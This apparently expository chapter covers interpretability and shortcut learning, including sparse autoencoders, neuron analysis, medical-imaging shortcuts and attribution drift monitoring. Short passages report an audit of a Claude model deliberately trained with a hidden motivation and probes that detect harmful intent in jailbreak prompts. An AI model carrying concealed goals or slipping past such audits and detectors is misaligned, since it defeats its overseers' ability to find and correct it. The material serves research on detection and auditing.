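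Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the effects of removing different features from two real language models. They picked features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of output words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Removing one of these typically changed the score of its main word by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing another feature of the same strength, active at the same place in the text, typically changed that score by only 0.02 to 0.13. The second feature may well affect something else, but the fact that it was active was poor evidence that it affected this word.

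Running the network once for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the feature by the change in the feature. This gives estimates for all features from a few passes through the network. The estimates were too small in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope over ten steps between the feature's original and changed values, which is integrated gradients applied to internal features instead of pixels.

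A feature can matter even if ablating it has little effect, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Someone who ablates these neurons one at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the network's activity and check whether the output changes as expected. If adding a "formal style" direction makes the prose formal, the direction can influence style, but this does not show that the network uses it only for style. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a single direction that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs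 of directions that each steered well for one task but, added together, steered for an unrelated one. Hewitt deliberately searched for these counterexamples, so they do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary work, but they are a good reason to test a direction at the strength the network itself uses.

### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of active features, which a trained researcher still has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal activity directly into sentences. It uses three copies of a language model. The first, which developers leave unchanged, supplies the activity. The second writes a description of that activity. The third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close, so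 the description has to carry information about the activity.

In one example, the company's model Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet. The description mentioned "rabbit" before Claude had written the line ending in that word.

A description can allow a close reconstruction and still contain false statements. Anthropic reports that the descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The reconstruction test also does not show whether the network uses what the description mentions. Testing that requires changing the activity and observing the output.

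To test whether the descriptions were useful, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor then had to work out the motivation without seeing the training data behind it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when other interpretability tools were available. The method writes hundreds of tokens for every piece of activity it describes, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much compute. Anthropic has used it mainly for investigations, including some before model releases.

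### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, from finding features to removing them, on a classifier with a known shortcut. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a public dataset. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. They trained a linear classifier on the activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

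The classifier had mostly learned to predict gender. Its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time, but their profession only 61.9 per cent of the time. In the group where it did worst, its accuracy was 24.4 per cent.

To repair the classifier, the researchers used their gradient estimates to find the 67 sparse autoencoder features that most affected its accuracy on the training data. For each feature, they read the passages in which it was most active and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data. They call the procedure SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming.

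| Method | Correct profession | Match with gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed automatically | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed automatically | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Human judgement, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
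| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On the balanced test, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. The repaired classifier came close to this rate and did about as well as one trained on balanced data from the start. Retraining on one-sided data did little to restore the shortcut because the features that carried it were no longer available.

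A rival method, the concept bottleneck, shows the classifier only how closely the activity matches a set of named concepts. The two automatic removal methods had an advantage over the human judges because they used the balanced data, with its gender labels, to find what contributed most to predicting gender. Human judgement still matched the automatic choice of features on overall accuracy and did better on the worst group. The researchers also tried to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

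They later repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features raised accuracy only from 67.7 to 76.0 per cent, apparently because it also damaged information about the profession. Retraining then raised accuracy to 95.0 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features made almost no difference.

People used knowledge that the training data could not provide, namely that gender does not determine profession. They could apply it because they understood the features well enough to judge them.

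But the task may have been too easy to show that sparse autoencoders were necessary. A reanalysis on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the one-sided data. The classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, with 89.2 per cent in the worst group. In the original setup, removing only the ten features located right after the model's input stage gave 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.5 per cent for removing all 55. So the original classifier's shortcut relied mostly on individual words, which a person can find and delete without looking inside the network.

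Deleting gendered words only works if someone already suspects that the model relies on gender. SHIFT could have exposed a shortcut that nobody had thought of, but this experiment didn't test that, because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves. A harder test would use a property that no list of words captures, such as the difference between a correct answer and one that flatters the user.

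### Where simple probes did better

Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on harmful intent, a property of this harder sort, and measured how well the resulting detectors worked under distribution shift. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that had not appeared in training.

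The ordinary linear probe on the raw activity was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on new prompts from the training sources but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. Autoencoder features had been expected to help, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts than one that can use every number in the raw activity.

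In another test, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. This probe also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information needed to recognise harmful intent.

The autoencoder's features did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. The linear probe might otherwise have learned them, so removing them slightly favours it in the comparison. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover such accidental patterns about as well.

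Smith and colleagues responded by deprioritising sparse autoencoder research, though they still recommend the tool for investigating puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* then described the team's broader shift from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to measuring progress on practical tasks. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and developing new ones only when those fail.

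In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that it had made a similar shift and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

A linear probe can reliably detect harmful intent without anyone knowing which aspects of the model's internal activity it uses. That is enough for a monitor that people test often, but it is less helpful for deciding in advance whether a model will keep working in new conditions. That decision requires knowing what the model itself relies on, which is the broader question SHIFT is used to address.

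### The argument over single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative.

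According to Cammarata, much of what looked like a random mixture is a neuron's original role extended to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak responses one counts and on what counts as one role. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages.

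Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in another Qwen model to zero on each pass, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because for a neuron that responds to Colorado, the model only has to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about other things.

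Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a research programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to one of the Gospels. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

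These findings seem to contradict the profession experiment, where people could interpret essentially no neurons. The two groups used the word "neuron" differently, which may partly explain the conflict. Marks and colleagues counted any single number in the network's activity as a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues counted only the hidden units of MLPs, the blocks within a layer that process each token separately. The 2024 evidence against neurons in this narrower sense is therefore weaker than it first appears.

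Critics doubt how much can be concluded from this work. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes the Stanford researcher Chris Potts as calling Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. These are broad judgements that don't refute any particular measurement.

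inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, makes a more specific objection. The study covers 23 open models and asks how many neurons each must keep active per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per token. Even if each one has a clear description, a person who wants to know what produced an answer has more of them to read.

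A practical advantage of neurons is that they can be found without training a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours.

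The description researchers give a neuron also depends on the text they examine, as earlier work cited by Shone and Dunlap found. A description that fits ordinary web pages may therefore be wrong for hospital notes, even though the neuron's weights are the same. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original reasons for studying networks this way was to predict how they would behave on inputs outside their training data.

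## Judging whether a relied-on feature will still work after release

Knowing that a model relies on a feature does not tell us that it will fail. Every model relies on something, and the people responsible for releasing it have to work out which of those things may stop predicting the right answer. For each important feature, they can ask:

- Why does this feature predict the answer in the training data?
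- What would break that link?
- Is the break likely where people will use the model?
- What test would show it?

The hotel model relied on breakfasts, which predicted the tax only because every guest ate one each day. If a guest skips breakfast, the number of breakfasts no longer predicts the tax. The manager knows how likely that is, and the model can be tested on a made-up guest who skips breakfast.

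In real cases the hardest part is usually finding out why the feature works, because neither the model nor its attributions contain the reason.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a model that used it to decide whom to admit would have turned away asthma patients, whose lower risk came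 from being treated in hospital.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed it in several ways, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and a network could then have recommended not admitting them.

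Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable additive model to 14,199 patients from the project, about 11 per cent of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

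The same model depended on doctors' habits in a less obvious way. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage. Zero meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, which suggests that doctors rarely ordered the test for people who looked healthy. The link between a zero and lower risk would disappear if a hospital began testing everyone, even if its patients were no sicker than before.

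An expert can delete the asthma term from an additive model or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it treats asthma patients as if asthma made no difference, but Caruana and colleagues say that their risk is much higher without hospital care. It is hard to estimate how much higher from these records, because so few of the asthma patients went without that care.

An ordinary test would not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so relying on asthma improved the score. Testing at a second hospital would not have helped either if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The link between asthma and lower risk stops holding once the model influences who gets that care. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana therefore said the unedited model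 was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide treatment.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

X-rays from different hospitals differ in their machines, settings and markings. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a neural network can use those differences. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent at the other two. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

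The AUC of 0.931 depended heavily on the mix of hospitals. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861, because most of the ill patients were at Mount Sinai and most of the well ones were at NIH. That ranking is useless within a single hospital, and there the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The researchers also trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each one.

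*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that it uses the hospital to predict disease. To check this, *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes measuring how closely the features a classifier uses for the diagnosis match those that identify, say, the scanner. Zech and colleagues tested the question experimentally with five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

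| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from carried no information about pneumonia, the network did about equally well at the hospitals it was trained on and in Indiana. The more information the hospital carried, the better the network scored at the training hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images from there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks relied on which hospital an image came from.

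Two years later, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset from a single region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

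DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. When the networks were tested on the dataset they hadn't been trained on, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. To check whether the gap came from different standards for calling an image positive, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The gap remained.

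DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that the COVID-19 networks were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice. But researchers still find shortcuts in newer medical models, using tests that developers can run before release.

### Editing the suspected feature

The most direct test is to change one feature, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. In a table of patients, this means changing asthma from "no" to "yes". Editing an image takes more care, because a clumsy edit may change the network's output for reasons unrelated to the feature.

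In saliency maps, the COVID-19 networks appeared to rely on laterality markers, the small letters or tokens that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. The positive image's predicted odds fell by a factor of nearly 300, but its predicted probability was still about 99 per cent. As a control, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

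In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to run this kind of test on newer models. They took X-rays with no recorded disease and made six versions of each, adding a different disease to each version. They then gave the images to four existing models, including two foundation models (models trained on very large datasets and used for many tasks). In all four, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction of a hernia. Even the least affected model gave higher scores for every other disease when the researchers added a lung mass.

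Very sick patients often have several diseases at once, so one disease helps predict another in hospital records. This link is weaker among patients with a single problem, and models that rely on it may report diseases these patients don't have.

Some of the changed predictions may have been correct, however, because the edits often enlarged the heart as well as adding the intended disease. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images was correct. Radiologists who reviewed 800 edited images found an enlarged heart in 92 per cent of those with added fluid in the lungs and in 35 to 50 per cent of those with other added diseases.

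Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited images. Its AUC at outside hospitals improved for five of the six diseases. But each edited image had only one added disease, and training on them replaced the original shortcut with a weaker, opposite one. The new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

### Testing cases where the correlation fails

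When editing is impractical, developers can look for real cases in which the suspected feature doesn't match the right answer. Suppose a model is meant to detect marker A in images of tumours, but instead detects marker B, which usually occurs with it. Suppose also that, of 100 tumours, 45 have both markers, 45 have neither, 5 have only A and 5 have only B. The model is right about 90 of the tumours overall, but wrong about all 10 that have only one marker.

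Testing the model within a group where B does not vary also exposes the problem. Among the 50 tumours with B, the model always predicts A, so it cannot distinguish the 45 that have A from the 5 that don't.

A recent study found this problem in real pathology models that predict molecular markers from tissue images. According to Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* (2026), the models' high accuracy often reflected correlations between markers, and their performance often declined within groups of patients defined by another marker or a tumour characteristic. The study concluded that such models should not replace molecular tests, although they may still help doctors decide which patients to test first.

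The test needs enough exceptions to the correlation, and a strong correlation leaves few. If a model is right about 5 of 10 tumours that are exceptions, its true accuracy on such tumours could be from about 20 to 80 per cent. The hotel's records and the first COVID-19 dataset contained no exceptions, so the only options were to edit the inputs or collect new data.

### Testing at a new site

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal a failure whose cause nobody had thought of, because many things change there at once. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8 per cent of the studies it covered had tested their models on outside data.

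A network can do well at a new hospital by relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at both the original and the outside hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will do well at both. Similarly, Zech and colleagues describe how a network trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, could learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. The network might then do well at many hospitals but miss patients arriving in an emergency department, who have no tube yet. A proper test would need X-rays taken before treatment, which could come from the original hospital.

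An average score can also hide a serious failure. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC across eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. But a network needs a cut-off score to decide whether to flag a patient, and the researchers had set the cut-offs using NIH data. The network flagged 42 per cent of the patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH, but fewer than 1 per cent of such patients at Stanford. At Stanford it still usually scored these patients higher than others, but almost all of their scores were below the cut-off.

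In Hanoi, the same network's average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 across the ten findings that could be compared. This is probably because panels of radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made more mistakes. The result of a site test therefore depends on the quality of the site's labels as well as on the model.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

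Editing a feature or looking for exceptions only works if you already suspect a particular feature. Inspecting the model can sometimes show you which one to suspect. Nobody had gone looking for a problem with asthma, but the rule was short and anyone with medical knowledge could see that it was strange. The COVID-19 case is weaker evidence for inspection, because DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that the networks were recognising the source of each image. They knew how other groups had assembled the data, and saliency maps helped them find out how the networks recognised the source. Even then, Janizek told the Allen School, a system could appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and the problems became clear only across many images.

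Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested discovery directly. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and to identify dog breeds. In some of the training sets they planted a shortcut in the images of one class. It was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly each network relied on it:

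reliance score = share of images that switch to the planted class when the shortcut is added, among images that the network had put in another class

A network counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut. Because it was known what these networks relied on, they could be used to grade attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. Influence functions list the training images that mattered most to a prediction.

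When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, attribution maps of the flawed networks highlighted it. But the maps often highlighted the tag for sound networks too, which would cause false alarms. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

The problem is harder to detect when an engineer doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps of such images from flawed and sound networks, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly, because for three of the four attribution methods the similarity between the two sets of maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or not much more by the paper's own guide. The maps did differ, but an engineer usually has no sound version of the network to compare with.

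The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

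| Explanation shown | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad (an attribution method) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the flawed classifier without a warning, and only the people using TCAV did so with one. SmoothGrad and TCAV made unwarned participants somewhat more cautious about the flawed classifier than about the sound one, but a median rating of 3 is unlikely to stop a release. The experiment covered one image task and artificial shortcuts, and a specialist studying a model for weeks might do better.

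*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task. However, a method could score well even if a busy engineer would not notice the shortcut in the pictures it produces.

Chapagai and colleagues tested the related idea that a doctor could spot a wrong prediction by seeing that the model had relied on the wrong part of the image. They measured how much of each saliency map fell on the chest. In Hanoi, about 57 per cent of one network's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42 per cent, while keeping the half with maps most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50 per cent. At NIH, selecting flags by their maps slightly increased the error rate. Adding the maps to an error detector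 based on confidence improved its AUC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital. A map concentrated on the chest is therefore little evidence that a prediction is right, and the relation between the two can reverse between hospitals.

Automated searches can examine more images than a person can, and some look for shortcuts in the data before anyone inspects the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *Transfer learning for predicting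 acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* (2025) describes a simpler check for a model that predicts heart attacks from heart tracings. The researchers tried to predict the outcome from only the recording machine's brand, software version, location and cart number.

These searches cover only the properties that someone chose to include. DeGrave and colleagues used a more open-ended method. They trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, then looked at what it changed. The network altered the lungs, as real disease would, but also the markers and the edges of the image. Nobody had to list those features in advance, but someone still had to decide which changes were medically relevant.

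### Why domain knowledge matters

An attribution for asthma would be the same negative number whether people with asthma were protected from pneumonia by the asthma itself or by the care doctors gave them. Only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can tell which is true, and the answer determines whether to use the model for admissions.

Developers can also use domain knowledge to identify possible shortcuts before training begins. The developers of an AI system for prostate biopsies named the scanner and the clinical site as likely shortcuts in their published plan (*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, 2025). They knew that their patient groups had different mixes of cancer grades and that different scanners had digitised the samples, so the look of an image could reveal the likely grade. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026),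 a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists documented shortcuts that other teams can check for, including the use of chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax and of the scanner to predict hip fractures.

Experts can also miss shortcuts in the data. Zech and colleagues discovered only after reviewing images by hand that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different manufacturer's scanners from the inpatient wards and stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a network built for that one hospital could have used the colours as a shortcut.

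A team that finds a shortcut may want to make the model ignore it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites an encouraging result for a pathology model. Researchers removed most of the information about which hospital an image came from, which reduced the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But according to the same review, the hospital or scanner may also be related to disease severity or to how patients were referred. If a hospital receives the worst cases from its region, a model that ignores the hospital may lose useful information, but one that relies on it may make errors when the referral policy changes.

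## Monitoring changes in reliance after release

A team that understands why a feature works may still not know when it will stop working. For example, a hospital can change its referral policy without telling the people who run the model, and the labels needed to detect the damage may take months to arrive. In the meantime, the team can recalculate the model's attributions on new data and check for attribution drift, which is a change over time in the attributions that a fixed model's features receive.

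In attribution drift, the data change but the model's formula stays the same. Model B from the hotel predicts a tax of 10 times the number of breakfasts. With a baseline of no breakfasts, the attribution for a guest who eats three is 30. If the kitchen's software stops recording breakfasts, every attribution falls to 0. Someone monitoring the attributions would notice within a day, without knowing what any guest owed.

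Monitoring the inputs directly can reveal the same shift as monitoring attributions. Attributions are calculated from the inputs and the model, so they add no new information about the correct answers. The argument for monitoring them is that they give more weight to changes that affect the output and help people find the features responsible.

### The procedure

1. Save the attributions from a reference period in which the model worked well.
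2. Calculate attributions for a sample of new data, using the same method, baseline and version of the model.
3. Measure the difference between the two sets.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.
5. Find the features whose attributions changed most, and look for the cause.

The reference can be the training data or an earlier period of use. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* calls a departure from the training data "skew" and a change during use "drift". Comparing with the training data can expose a fault that has been there since release, which comparing this week with last week would miss. Google's service runs the comparison every 24 hours by default and can run it every hour.

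A low threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms, which add up quickly when a model has many features. Suppose a team checks 400 features a day, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm. If the features vary independently, the team will get at least one false alarm about every third day.

A change in reliance often has a cause outside the model. Google Cloud lists changes to data sources, to logging and to the mix or behaviour of users, and updates to other models whose outputs serve as features. Amazon's service publishes each feature's average attribution, according to its *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, so an operator can see which attributions changed. Simpler checks may be enough to find the cause. In an example from *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), an alert about the wrong number of columns leads an operator to discover that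 another service has stopped splitting a category into separate yes-or-no columns. The quickest remedy may then be to go back to the previous deployment.

Sometimes people want to know about the change in the world itself. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) applied attributions to emergency hospital admissions during COVID-19, partly to detect new health risks.

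### The Google incident of October 2019

In October 2019 Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer working on models that recommend content to billions of users a day, received an automatic alert. One feature had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) calls the feature F1.

Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features, F4 and F6, became more important in the new version and made up for F1, and quality recovered. A separate team supplied F1, and an investigation found that an infrastructure migration had greatly reduced F1's coverage, the share of cases in which it had a value.

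Retraining worked because F4 and F6 could supply much of the information that F1 no longer did. Without them, a retrained model would have learned to ignore F1 but would not have recovered its accuracy.

A count of missing values would probably have exposed this fault too. The attribution alert also showed that the missing feature mattered, which is useful when many features have gaps and most gaps do little harm. Taly and Sato told the story to introduce a commercial monitoring service. They don't report how much accuracy fell or how many other alerts were false, so the incident shows that the method can work, but we can't tell from it how often.

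### Three measures of attribution drift

Google's service compares the average size of each feature's attributions, ignoring their signs:

change for feature j = mean of |φⱼ| in the new data − mean of |φⱼ| in the reference data

The result is in the same units as the prediction. If a model predicts house prices in dollars, a change of 5,000 means the feature now moves the predicted price by 5,000 dollars more, on average, than it did before. Taly and Sato also point out that attributions can be added together, so a team can monitor the total for related features, such as city and school district.

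Ignoring the signs of attributions can hide a change. If half of a feature's attributions are 5 and half are −5, and later all of them are 5, the mean absolute value is 5 in both periods.

Amazon's service compares the order of the features. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives an invented example of a model for college admissions.

| Feature | Training attribution | Live attribution |
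|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The measure is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which is also used to grade search results:

DCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG with features in live order / DCG with features in training order

Here fᵢ is the feature in position i, and a(fᵢ) is its attribution in the training data. With the features in live order, DCG is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.715. In training order, it is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The ratio is 0.69, and Amazon's service raises an alarm when the ratio is below 0.90.

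The live attributions affect NDCG only through their order. If all three fell by 90 per cent, NDCG would still be 1. If the SAT score and the grade average swapped places, NDCG would be 0.93, which would not trigger an alarm even though the model's most important feature had changed.

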